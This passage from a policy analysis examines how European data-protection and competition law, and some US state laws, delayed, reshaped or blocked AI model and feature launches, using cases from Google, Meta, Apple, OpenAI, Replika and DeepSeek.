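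Press coverage has somewhat overstated the effect. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, attributes the whole 11% to EU data protection rules, but that figure includes releases that were late for other reasons. If regulation was the main cause of the same share of cases in the EU as in the EU and UK combined, it held back about 9% of releases.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, and it mattered most where a company had trained a model on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text-only models, probably because a face or a voice can identify someone. The dataset begins in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, so it can't be used to tell what launches would have looked like without the law.

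Meta's high rate pulls up the average. If Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, for example, the other three companies' combined rate in the EU would be only about 6%. One of the missing releases was Llama 4, which Meta launched everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Meta had particular reasons to be cautious, because it wanted to train its models on its users' posts and had already paid large fines for breaking privacy law. Arnal (2025) notes in *AI at Risk in the EU* that the Irish data protection authority issued 87% of GDPR fines across the EU, according to the authority's 2023 annual report, and that most of these were against Meta.

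One legal dispute can delay several of a company's models, so the 56 cases probably reflect far fewer separate decisions. If Meta had settled its disagreement with regulators earlier, the EU figure might have been noticeably lower.

John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, told Markeviciute's outlet that policymakers should take delays into account when designing and implementing AI rules. That seems right, but the study measures only what Europeans lost by waiting. The consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb argue that developers should instead make products that protect their customers' safety and privacy. The researchers did not examine whether late models were any safer when they arrived, which one would need to know to weigh the two concerns. The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus probably made little difference to the model itself. European developers could already use it through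 the programming interface, so any changes Anthropic made in that time more likely concerned the consumer service.

### Similar law, fewer delays in the UK

The EU had more delays than the UK, even though the UK kept the GDPR in broadly the same form after leaving the EU, so the wording of the law alone doesn't explain the difference. GovAI's researchers think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

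Arnal links the EU's slower launches to the number of authorities that interpret its data protection law. The UK has one such authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). A company launching across the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein could face up to 46 interpretations of the same law: one from each of the 27 member states, 16 from German regional authorities, and one from each of the three non-EU countries. The European Data Protection Board is supposed to coordinate these authorities, but companies have told the European Commission that some do not follow its guidelines.

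In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train AI on users' posts. Three months later, it announced that it would go ahead in the UK, with a simpler way for users to object. The European Data Protection Board published its opinion on such training three months after that, but left national authorities to assess each model separately.

Another possible explanation for the UK's lower rate is weak enforcement. The ICO never formally approved Meta's plan, and it rarely punishes anyone. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024/25*, notes that the ICO issued no enforcement notices under the UK GDPR that year, which he regards as part of a serious weakening of data protection. Open Rights Group makes a similar criticism in *ICO’s failure to enforce is putting the public at risk*, and notes that the ICO closed several complaints about Meta's use of personal data for AI.

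Companies may therefore have launched sooner in the UK because they knew what the law required, or because they expected no penalty for getting it wrong. GovAI's figures can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters for policy. The EU could give companies faster answers about the law without protecting people less, while copying weak enforcement would reduce that protection.

Neither explanation accounts for most of the EU's delays. If the EU had matched the UK's rate, it would still have had about 27 late or missing releases instead of 41. Arnal argues that the problem is how the EU implements the GDPR, not the law itself, but some of those 27 might come from the law's wording, which the two markets share, or from causes unrelated to regulation. Companies may also plan one launch for all of Europe, in which case a problem in the EU would delay the UK as well.

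The UK's lower rate of late releases is more striking because its market is smaller. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that companies might leave the UK if it introduced requirements they did not already meet elsewhere. The UK has mostly avoided this problem with data protection, because a product redesigned for the EU's GDPR should need few further changes to comply with the British version.

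Late releases became less common in both the EU and the UK. GovAI's researchers suggest that this was because the companies had grown from research organisations into businesses with compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had made the law clearer. Both changes happened over the same years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### Why the AI Act hardly appears in the data

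The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten of the dataset's 96 months, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study could have detected companies holding models back in anticipation, but not their response to an actual investigation or fine. The researchers caution that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

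Some companies launched during those ten months without meeting all of the Act's requirements. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies had published only very brief descriptions, much like those for their earlier models, instead of the required summary of training material. A company that can launch first and finish the paperwork later has little reason to delay, so the lack of delays does not show that the duties were easy to meet.

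Compliance was still incomplete when enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found obvious gaps even in the summaries that companies had published. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which version. The archive changes with each update, so readers could not tell which pages were used to train each model.

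### Releases since May 2026

The absence of delays in early 2026 applies only to publicly released models. During the same months, developers gave only selected organisations access to several other models, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. A European company without access to one of these was in much the same position as if the developer had withheld the model from Europe, but most American companies lacked access too.

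In June, Anthropic shut off all access to two of its models in response to a US government restriction on foreign nationals' access to them, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The company said it could not reliably comply with the restriction. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) identifies the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable had been widely available.

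The case shows how the wording of a rule can turn a partial withdrawal into a complete one. A company can estimate a user's location from an IP address, but not the user's nationality. If the restriction had applied to users outside the US, Anthropic might have been able to block them by location and keep serving users in the US. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the US. GovAI's researchers think that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

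The Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them since 2 August (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). There appear to be no news reports since then of a company withholding a publicly released model from the EU. A systematic comparison of launch dates would be stronger evidence, because the press could easily miss a short delay or the absence of a minor model.

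The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). This is poor evidence that enforcement of the AI Act has begun to delay releases, because the wait overlapped with the American restrictions and Anthropic decided who could use the model.

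## AI features withheld from the EU, case by case

GovAI counted models that were released late but did not check whether they had changed by then. Individual cases can help show this, because companies and regulators often announced what had changed. Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, is an early example.

### Google Bard

Google opened Bard to users in the US and the UK on 21 March 2023. On 10 May it extended the service to more than 180 countries and territories, none of them in the EU. It gave no specific reason, saying only that it would expand in line with local regulations. Italy's data protection authority had acted against ChatGPT at the end of March, so Google had reason to expect scrutiny.

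The legal problem became public in June, when Google told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator under the GDPR, that it intended to launch Bard in the EU that week. The commission replied that it had received neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment, in which a firm sets out the risks to people's data and how it will reduce them. The GDPR generally lets firms launch without permission, but it requires this assessment before any high-risk use of data. Google postponed the launch.

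Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, 114 days after the US launch and about a month later than planned. The Irish regulator said that Google had given users more information, changed the controls available to them, and agreed to report back after three months. Neither Google nor the regulator announced any change to the model or its training data.

Google probably lost fewer users to the delay than the size of the EU suggests. Until July, Bard worked only in English, Japanese and Korean, so most Europeans would have had to use it in a foreign language. The update that brought it to the EU also added more than 40 languages. British users had Bard from the first day, although the UK has a similar data protection law.

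### Meta AI and the pause in training

Meta launched its Meta AI assistant in the US in September 2023. It planned to start training its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe on 26 June 2024, relying on its "legitimate interest" under the GDPR. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed users' consent and had made it hard for them to object. The Irish regulator and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office asked Meta to wait, and Meta announced on 14 June that it would pause the plan.

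Meta called the request to pause a setback for European innovation. It said that without local data it could offer only a "second-rate experience", so it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for the time being.

Nine months later, in March 2025, Meta launched the assistant in the EU as a text chatbot in six European languages. Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. Unlike Americans, Europeans could not use the assistant to create or edit images.

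A launch had therefore been possible without European posts. Meta may have decided it was losing too many users to rivals, or felt safer after the European Data Protection Board published its opinion on AI training in December 2024. If the first explanation is right, Meta could have launched the same limited chatbot in 2024.

In the UK, Meta revived its training plans after three months and began offering the assistant in October 2024, five months before the EU.

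Meta began training on EU users' posts on 27 May 2025, 11 months later than planned. The Irish regulator listed several changes that Meta had made in the meantime: clearer notices to users, more time to object, an easier objection form, and measures to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's output. Meta still did not ask users for consent. A German consumer group sought an injunction on that ground, but a court in Cologne refused it four days before the training began.

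This delay led to better protection, though less than the complainants wanted. An easier objection form helps only people who notice it, and people who do not use Facebook or Instagram may still appear in other users' posts.

### Licences that exclude European developers

In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, from the EU. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the problem was the GDPR's effect on training with European users' data, not the AI Act, and that Meta still planned to release the model in the UK.

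The model came out that September as part of Llama 3.2, a family of models that developers can download and run themselves. Meta let EU developers use the text-only versions, but it did not license the versions that could read images to individuals living in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. It repeated the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025. All the Llama 4 models could handle images, so EU developers had no text-only version to use. Meta does not appear to have lifted either restriction.

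The licence makes an exception for end users. If an American company builds an app on Llama 4, people in the EU may use it, but a company based in Paris may not build the same app. The restriction therefore falls mainly on European developers. It does little to protect people whose data might be in the model, because Meta had finished training the model before it wrote the licence. A European developer could get a copy from someone else, since the barrier is legal, not technical, but few businesses would want to depend on software they have no right to use.

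### The first Apple Intelligence delay

Apple's first large AI delay in the EU involved the Digital Markets Act (DMA). On 21 June 2024, Apple said it would not offer Apple Intelligence, a set of writing, image and assistant features, to EU users that year. It also withheld two other features, one for controlling an iPhone from a Mac and one for sharing screens. Apple said it was concerned that the DMA's interoperability requirements could force it to weaken the privacy and security of its products.

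Apple was referring to its duty to open its operating system to rivals, which it must do free of charge, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's announcement as an open admission that the company was using the features to disable competition. Apple had not said that, and a company could fear the security risks of sharing access without wanting to shut out rivals.

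Apple Intelligence launched in the US on 28 October 2024. EU Mac users could use it from the same day if they set their computers to US English. It reached EU iPhones and iPads on 31 March 2025, 154 days after the US launch.

When Apple launched the features on EU phones, it announced no new access for rivals, and the DMA had not changed. This looks suspicious by the test suggested earlier for bargaining, which is whether a firm returns with the same product under the same rule. But Apple and the Commission may have settled some legal questions in private. The update of 31 March also added French, German, Italian and Spanish for users everywhere. Before then, Apple had not been ready to serve most Europeans in their own languages, so it lost little by holding the features back.

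A later Apple feature did need technical changes. Live Translation, which translates conversations through AirPods headphones, launched in September 2025, but not in the EU. Apple said it needed more engineering work to comply with the DMA while keeping conversations private from other companies. The feature arrived in the EU that December. The three-month delay for this single function suggests that Apple can adapt its AI features to the DMA fairly quickly when the task is small.

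### Siri AI on some devices but not others

Siri AI is a much larger task because it can read a user's messages and files and take actions in other apps. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 but gave no timeline for releasing it on iPhones and iPads in the EU, as Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

EU users do not get the new app for returning to earlier conversations, the writing tools, the Siri mode in the iPhone's camera or an expanded feature for asking about what the camera shows. Developers in the EU cannot test the new functions in their iPhone and iPad apps, even if most of their customers are American.

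Apple did offer Siri AI to EU users of its Mac computers and Vision Pro headset. The Commission has designated Apple as a gatekeeper for iOS (the iPhone's operating system), iPadOS, the App Store and the Safari browser, but not for the Mac or Vision Pro operating systems. The iOS designation dates from September 2023 and the iPadOS designation from 29 April 2024, according to the Apple news site Apfelpatient.

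| Device | Operating system designated under the DMA | Siri AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Yes | No |
| iPad | Yes | No |
| Apple Watch | No | No, because it needs an iPhone that has Siri AI |
| Mac | No | Yes |
| Vision Pro | No | Yes |

This pattern is unusually good evidence about which law mattered. The GDPR and the AI Act apply equally to assistants on Macs and phones, so neither easily explains why Apple launched on the Mac but not the phone. Nor would a general reluctance to do business in Europe. Apfelpatient concludes that designation is the only variable that fits.

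That is slightly overstated, since phones and computers differ in other ways. Mac programs have long been able to read files and control other programs with the user's permission, while Apple restricts iPhone apps much more tightly. Rival assistants therefore have less to gain from new access on a Mac. The Vision Pro is a better comparison because its system is closed much like the iPhone's, and Apple still launched Siri AI on it. The headset has few users, but the DMA is still the best available explanation for the difference.

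Apple's motive is unclear from this pattern. If Apple could not safely open the iPhone to rivals, it would withhold Siri AI only where the DMA required it to open up, but it would do the same if it wanted to put pressure on the Commission. Withholding the assistant from Macs as well would annoy customers, and the Commission would have no requirement there to relax.

Apfelpatient adds that Siri AI will not launch in China at first either, for separate regulatory reasons.

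### The Trusted System Agent and the 18-month plan

Apple proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent to address the security risks it saw in opening the iPhone to rival assistants. Rival assistants would use the same functions as Siri AI, but only through this intermediary. If a user asked a rival assistant to send a message, the assistant would presumably pass the request to Apple's software, which could check it before the message was sent. Apple did not specify in its announcement what the intermediary would check or which requests it would refuse.

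Apple also proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the Trusted System Agent gradually over 18 months. The Commission rejected this and, by Apple's account, every other proposal.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching new products and that the decision was Apple's alone, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a way to comply. He called EU law "non-negotiable" and compared the request to a driver asking the police for an exemption from the speed limit.

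The two accounts probably describe the same plan, though they sound contradictory. If Siri AI launched first and rivals got equivalent access over the following 18 months, Apple would be introducing a safeguard, as it says, while being exempt from part of its duty to rivals until the work was finished, as the Commission says. In a later written answer, the Commission said that Apple had made no concrete compliant proposal beyond asking for an exemption of "18+ months". Neither side appears to have published the proposal, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the Trusted System Agent Apple had designed.

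The DMA does not prohibit Siri AI, but Apple may still have been unable to launch it in September, because a law can permit a product on conditions that take a long time to meet. Regnier himself said that Apple had been "unable to develop interoperability solutions" meeting EU privacy and security standards, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations* (2026). This implies that the engineering was difficult, which is close to Apple's position, but Regnier and Apple disagree about who should wait while Apple does the work.

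Under Apple's plan, its competitors would have had to wait eighteen months. The Commission feared that this would entrench Apple in a new market before anyone else could compete on equal terms. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics think tank, explains that access to the phone matters so much because most people carry only one, so a company that cannot reach users on that phone cannot serve them properly. Eighteen months is also a long time in AI. People might teach one assistant their habits, connect it to their apps, and then have little reason to try another.

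For now, EU iPhone users are still waiting for Siri AI. Its absence puts Apple and its rivals on more equal terms there, but it does not open the iPhone further to rivals, because Apple has no duty to share Siri AI's functions until it offers them. People can still install a rival's chatbot as an ordinary app, but the rival gets no deeper access to the phone than before.

Apple could also hold back Siri AI until the Trusted System Agent is ready and launch both together. If the work really takes 18 months and Apple started it in June 2026, that would be in December 2027. A much earlier launch would suggest that Apple had overestimated the work, unless rivals still lacked equal access, in which case the Commission would have given way or accepted a narrower reading of the duty.

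### How clear the duty is

Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, objects to the comparison with a speed limit because a driver can read the limit on a sign, while a gatekeeper has to propose a solution and wait for the Commission to evaluate it. Many technology companies describe the standards for that evaluation as "moving goalposts".

Her criticism applies to only part of the Siri AI dispute. The duty to give rivals equivalent access is fairly clear, and a plan to provide it 18 months late was likely to fail. It is much less clear which security restrictions Apple may impose on those rivals. The restrictions must be proportionate, but regulators have little experience of judging the risks of an assistant that can act in other apps. A mistake could be expensive for Apple, which the Commission fined €500 million in April 2025 after finding that it had broken a different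 DMA rule in its App Store.

The Commission can address this kind of uncertainty through a specification proceeding, in which it consults other companies and the public and, within six months, issues binding instructions on what a gatekeeper must do. It imposes no fine, because it is not deciding whether the gatekeeper broke the law. A gatekeeper can ask the Commission to examine a planned solution, but the Commission may decline. The two proceedings it has completed for Apple cover connected devices, such as watches and headphones, and how Apple handles requests for access, so they give little direct guidance on AI assistants.

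Google has received such guidance for Android. The European Commission opened that case on 27 January 2026 and adopted its decision on 16 July, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The decision covers 11 Android features that matter to AI services. The draft measures published in April would let a rival assistant send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo, which is the kind of access Apple considers dangerous.

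The final decision was more flexible than the draft. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports that the decision lets rivals use five restricted features only after they pass a certification scheme run by Google. The article criticises this for giving Google back some of the control over competitors that the draft had taken away. The decision is an encouraging precedent for Apple because it shows that the Commission will let a gatekeeper screen companies before they get the most sensitive access. But it came five weeks after Apple's announcement, so Apple could not have relied on it in June.

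The Android case also weakens the claim that the DMA forces a gatekeeper to withhold its assistant. Google kept Gemini on European Android phones while the Commission worked out the details. Google was in an easier position than Apple, because Gemini was already on sale and Android was already more open than iOS.

### Whether Apple is bargaining

Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, suspects that the company is holding Siri AI back partly so that frustrated customers will put pressure on the Commission. He draws a parallel with the first Apple Intelligence delay. Van Genabith (2026), who reports Gurman's view in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, notes that Apple has not confirmed any such strategy.

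A stronger precedent involves a non-AI feature. In February 2024, Apple announced that it would remove Home Screen web apps in the EU. These are websites that users can save to an iPhone and open like ordinary apps. Apple said that the DMA required it to support other companies' browser engines, and that making web apps secure with those engines would need a new architecture. On 1 March, after talks with the Commission, Apple said it would keep the feature. The Commission maintains that removing the feature was neither required nor justified under the DMA.

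Apple dropped the plan about two weeks after describing a serious security obstacle, with no change in the law. But it kept web apps running only on its own browser engine, which avoided the security problem. The talks may have convinced Apple that the Commission would tolerate this for the time being. If so, Apple reversed course because it understood the rule better, and its original warning could have been sincere.

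MobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls the DMA a pretext. It argues that Apple could have launched Siri AI without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini, and suggests that the assistant was unfinished and still lacked many languages. Siri AI is available on Macs in the EU, which counts against the idea that it was too unfinished to launch. The missing languages are more relevant, though they would affect Macs as much as phones. As in 2024, they mean that Apple loses less by waiting, because many Europeans could not yet use the assistant in their own language anyway. The DMA could therefore be the real obstacle even if Apple has little reason to resolve it quickly.

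### The position in December 2026

Talks continued over the summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*, reports that Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, held a video call on 30 June. The call did not produce a launch date. Apple released its new operating systems on 14 September without Siri AI in the EU versions for iPhone and iPad, as it had announced.

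*Siri AI sur iPhone* (Rahmoune, 2026) described the assistant in early October as still absent from European iPhones, though EU Mac users already had it. Gurman thought a delay of about five months was the best Europeans could hope for. That would mean February 2027 if counted from the September release, or March if counted from October, as in van Genabith's headline. Either would be close to the 154 days that EU iPhone users waited for the first version of Apple Intelligence.

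By 2 November the outlook had apparently improved, and a mobiFlip headline used the word "optimistic". But Apple had announced no EU launch by 18 November and appears to have announced none since. As of early December 2026, Siri AI remains unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU.

### Gemini Spark and missing explanations

In September 2026, Gemini Spark, part of Google's Gemini range, was unavailable in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the UK, and Google gave no reason.

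Data protection law fits the countries affected better than the DMA, the law at issue in the Siri AI dispute. Neither the DMA nor the AI Act applies in Switzerland or the UK, but the UK kept its version of the GDPR and Switzerland has a similar law of its own.

A good fit is still weak evidence, because companies often treat these countries as one region when they plan a launch, so a legal problem in the EU alone could have kept the product out of all of them. Google may also have been short of computing power, or wanted to test the product in fewer countries first. With Siri AI, Apple named the law, the Commission confirmed discussing it with Apple, and the pattern across devices supported the explanation. None of this evidence is available for Gemini Spark, so its absence should not count as a withdrawal caused by regulation until there is better evidence.

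### How the cases turned out

In the table, "redesigned" means the company made or announced any change, however small, before the EU launch. The table lists the laws that the company, the regulator or press reports identified.

| Outcome | Product | Law | First launch or planned date | EU launch | What differed in the EU version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned | Google Bard | GDPR | March 2023 (US and UK) | July 2023 | More information and user controls; no announced change to the model |
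| Redesigned | Meta AI assistant | GDPR | September 2023 (US) | March 2025 | Text only; model not trained on EU users' data |
| Redesigned | Meta's training on EU posts | GDPR | Planned for June 2024 | May 2025 | Longer notice, easier objections, more filtering of data |
| Redesigned | Apple's Live Translation with AirPods | DMA | September 2025 | December 2025 | Extra engineering work to comply with the DMA |
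| Delayed unchanged | Apple Intelligence on iPhone and iPad | DMA | October 2024 (US) | March 2025 | No announced change for rivals; new languages added worldwide |
| Still absent | Llama 3.2 image models and Llama 4, for EU developers | GDPR, according to Axios | September 2024 and April 2025 | None | – |
| Still absent | Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | DMA | September 2026 | None by early December 2026 | – |
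| Absent when last reported | Gemini Spark | None given | 2026 | None by September 2026 | – |

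## How firms answered bans, orders and lawsuits over particular AI functions

Apple and Google had to work out for themselves how broad laws applied to their new products. In other cases, a regulator, a legislature or a group of plaintiffs objects to one particular function, so the firm knows what the complaint is, though not always what would settle it. The best-known cases come from published decisions and heavily reported disputes. Firms probably withdraw features less often than these cases suggest, because a firm that quietly changes a setting after a regulator's letter rarely makes the news.

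### ChatGPT's month offline in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the billing details of some subscribers. OpenAI fixed it the same day (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated.

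Most of the order had little to do with the bug. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four faults that the Garante found under the GDPR. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training on that data. ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13. The Garante gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to address these faults, but did not yet specify a remedy. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

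The remedy came 12 days after the first order, once OpenAI had offered to cooperate and its managers had met the Garante by video. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April if it wanted the block lifted:

- a public notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data
- a way for people, including non-users, to object to that use
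- a way to have false statements about oneself corrected
- a link to the privacy notice that people could read before signing up
- a new legal basis for training on users' data, either consent or legitimate interest
- a way for users to object, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest
- a page asking users in Italy for their age and turning away those who said they were minors

None of these required OpenAI to retrain its model. If OpenAI was technically unable to correct a false statement about someone, the Garante allowed it to erase that person's data instead. For the time being, the Garante also let the age check rely on the age users typed in.

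ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the first order and 17 days after the list. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it had "addressed or clarified" the issues, which leaves unclear how many of them it had resolved by changing the service rather than explaining it. Some changes also applied outside Italy. Cyprus Mail (2023) reported that the new objection form was for users throughout the EU. Security Affairs' *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands* quotes the Garante's announcement, which describes a notice addressed to people "in Europe and elsewhere".

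### The fine and the court

The two remaining measures had later deadlines. One was a plan for real age verification, for which OpenAI hired Yoti, a company that could check a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. The other was a campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data. OpenAI ran a short campaign without agreeing its content with the Garante, which considered the campaign inadequate.

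In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, or 1.58% of its worldwide turnover in 2023, and ordered it to run a new six-month campaign. The grounds included the missing age checks, the poor privacy notice, the first campaign and OpenAI's failure to report the data breach to the Garante. According to Chiara, the Garante counted the company's corrections in its favour when setting the amount. Complying therefore reduced the penalty for what OpenAI had done before the block but did not remove it.

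OpenAI challenged the fine in a Rome court, which suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Under the GDPR, a company with an office in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that office is. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian block, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened proceedings to impose a fine. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland once the subsidiary was recognised. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were already over, but the judge found no legal basis for treating those violations differently.

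On this reading, a firm can move a pending case to another country by opening an office there before the regulator decides. The annulment did not undo the redesign, because OpenAI had made its changes eighteen months before the fine, to get back into Italy. The block affected the product far more than the fine did.

### Replika and the missing list

Two months before the ChatGPT order, the Garante had issued a similar one against Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. Its maker, the American company Luka, asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Replika did not turn users away even when they said they were minors, and app store reviewers complained of sexually inappropriate replies.

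Luka promptly blocked access from Italy, and in March and again in April it asked for the order to be lifted. It added an age gate to its sign-up pages and stopped offering sexual conversations to new users. In June it offered to end sexual conversations altogether in Italy, where it would run a free version and a paid version that was romantic but not sexual. The payment card would also serve as an age check.

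The Garante set its conditions on 22 June, 140 days after the block. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) lists six of them:

- a better privacy notice
- an age gate
- a waiting period, to stop a rejected child from simply typing in another birthday
- an easy way for people to exercise their data rights
- a plan for keeping minors out
- a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies

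In the end, the regulator did not ask Luka to stop sexual conversations with adults, although the company had offered to. Luka had spent months guessing what would satisfy the regulator, while OpenAI never had to guess for long.

In July 2023 Luka said it had met all the Garante's conditions and would apply the measures when it reopened in Italy. It is unclear when, or whether, it did. An article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP describes the Garante's 2025 decision as reaffirming the ban, although the Garante had agreed in 2023 to suspend the block if Luka met the conditions. The 2025 decision fined Luka €5 million and gave it 30 days to fix its privacy notice and age gate. Luka's redesign did not work very well, since a child could still get past the gate by entering an adult's age and correcting it later in the profile.

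### DeepSeek's two answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, withdrew in one Italian case and redesigned in another. On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked how DeepSeek used Italians' data. The company replied the next day that the GDPR did not apply to it, that it had never planned to enter the Italian market, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores.

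In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante rejected this and imposed a "definitive" limit on processing Italians' data, without listing any changes that would end it. DeepSeek could have fixed some of the faults in obvious ways, by translating its English-only privacy policy and appointing a representative in the EU, but storing the data in China was a harder problem. The withdrawal was also incomplete, because people who had already registered could still use the chatbot through the website.

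The second case concerned consumer law. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, false statements that chatbots make up. DeepSeek's existing warning was a short note in English that the answers were AI-generated and "for reference only". This time the company hired lawyers, attended a hearing and proposed its own remedies. AGCM (2025) accepted a permanent warning in Italian, extra warnings on medical, legal and financial answers, and a full Italian translation of the terms of use. It noted that this would be DeepSeek's first country-specific version.

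DeepSeek also promised to reduce the hallucinations themselves. Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI told the *South China Morning Post* that the new warnings would be fairly easy, but the technical improvements were "harder to guarantee" (*DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe*, republished by The Star, 2026). The company risked a fine of up to €10 million if it failed to deliver.

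A translated warning costs almost nothing, which probably explains much of the difference. The procedures also differed. The AGCM let DeepSeek offer a remedy and negotiate over it for months, whereas the Garante acted two days after its first letter, and DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice centre, writes that DeepSeek returned after making commitments on data protection. The AGCM's December 2025 decision does not support this. It describes the app as removed from Italian stores and the website as accessible from Italy since 2023.

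### Face recognition in Illinois

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires firms to explain the purpose in writing and get a person's written consent before scanning their face. Anyone whose face is scanned without consent can sue the firm for $1,000, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, without having to show any other harm.

Legal damages can be large compared with what a minor feature earns. If face recognition brings in $5 per user per year, one successful claim for $1,000 cancels a year's revenue from 200 users. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that suggested whom to tag in photographs. In November 2021 it shut the system down worldwide, citing wider public concern and unsettled rules.

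Consent is easy to get when the person being scanned is also the customer. In May 2022 Meta switched off some augmented-reality filters, which place effects over a user's face, in Illinois and Texas, which have similar laws. Meta insisted that the filters did not recognise anyone and that the laws did not cover them, but said it wanted to avoid lawsuits. It planned to bring the filters back and ask users for permission.

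Home cameras are much harder to adapt because they have to scan a face before they can tell whose it is. A doorbell's owner can agree to a scan, but the neighbours and couriers who come to the door have not. Google withheld a Nest camera feature that recognises familiar faces from users in Illinois, and Amazon withheld a similar feature there when it launched it for Ring doorbells in December 2025. Sony went further and did not sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognises the people around it, in Illinois.

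Illinois softened the law in August 2024. A person can now recover damages only once, rather than for every scan, and an electronic signature counts as written consent. Amazon still left the state out over a year later, which suggests that firms were withholding these products because of the need to get consent from passers-by, and not just because of the size of the damages. For passers-by, the withdrawal does what the law was meant to do. But Illinois has also missed out on some protection, because Meta left out Illinois and Texas when it began testing face recognition in 2024 to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces.

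### Limits on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois barred firms from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Under the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the patient's consent, record-keeping. They may not let it make treatment decisions on its own or conduct therapy with patients. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each.

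Illinois had specified a fix, but it would have required a cheap app to operate like a clinic. Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, blocked users in the state and urged them to complain to their legislators. Earkick remained available there and changed its description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". The law exempts self-help materials, so the new label may matter legally, but it did not make the conversations safer.

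General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT remained available, and people can ask them for the same kind of help. If a law depends on what a firm says its product is for, the firm has a reason to change the description before changing the product. Such a law also most affects products whose makers openly call them therapeutic, some of which may have better safeguards than a general chatbot.

### Character.AI and open-ended chat for minors

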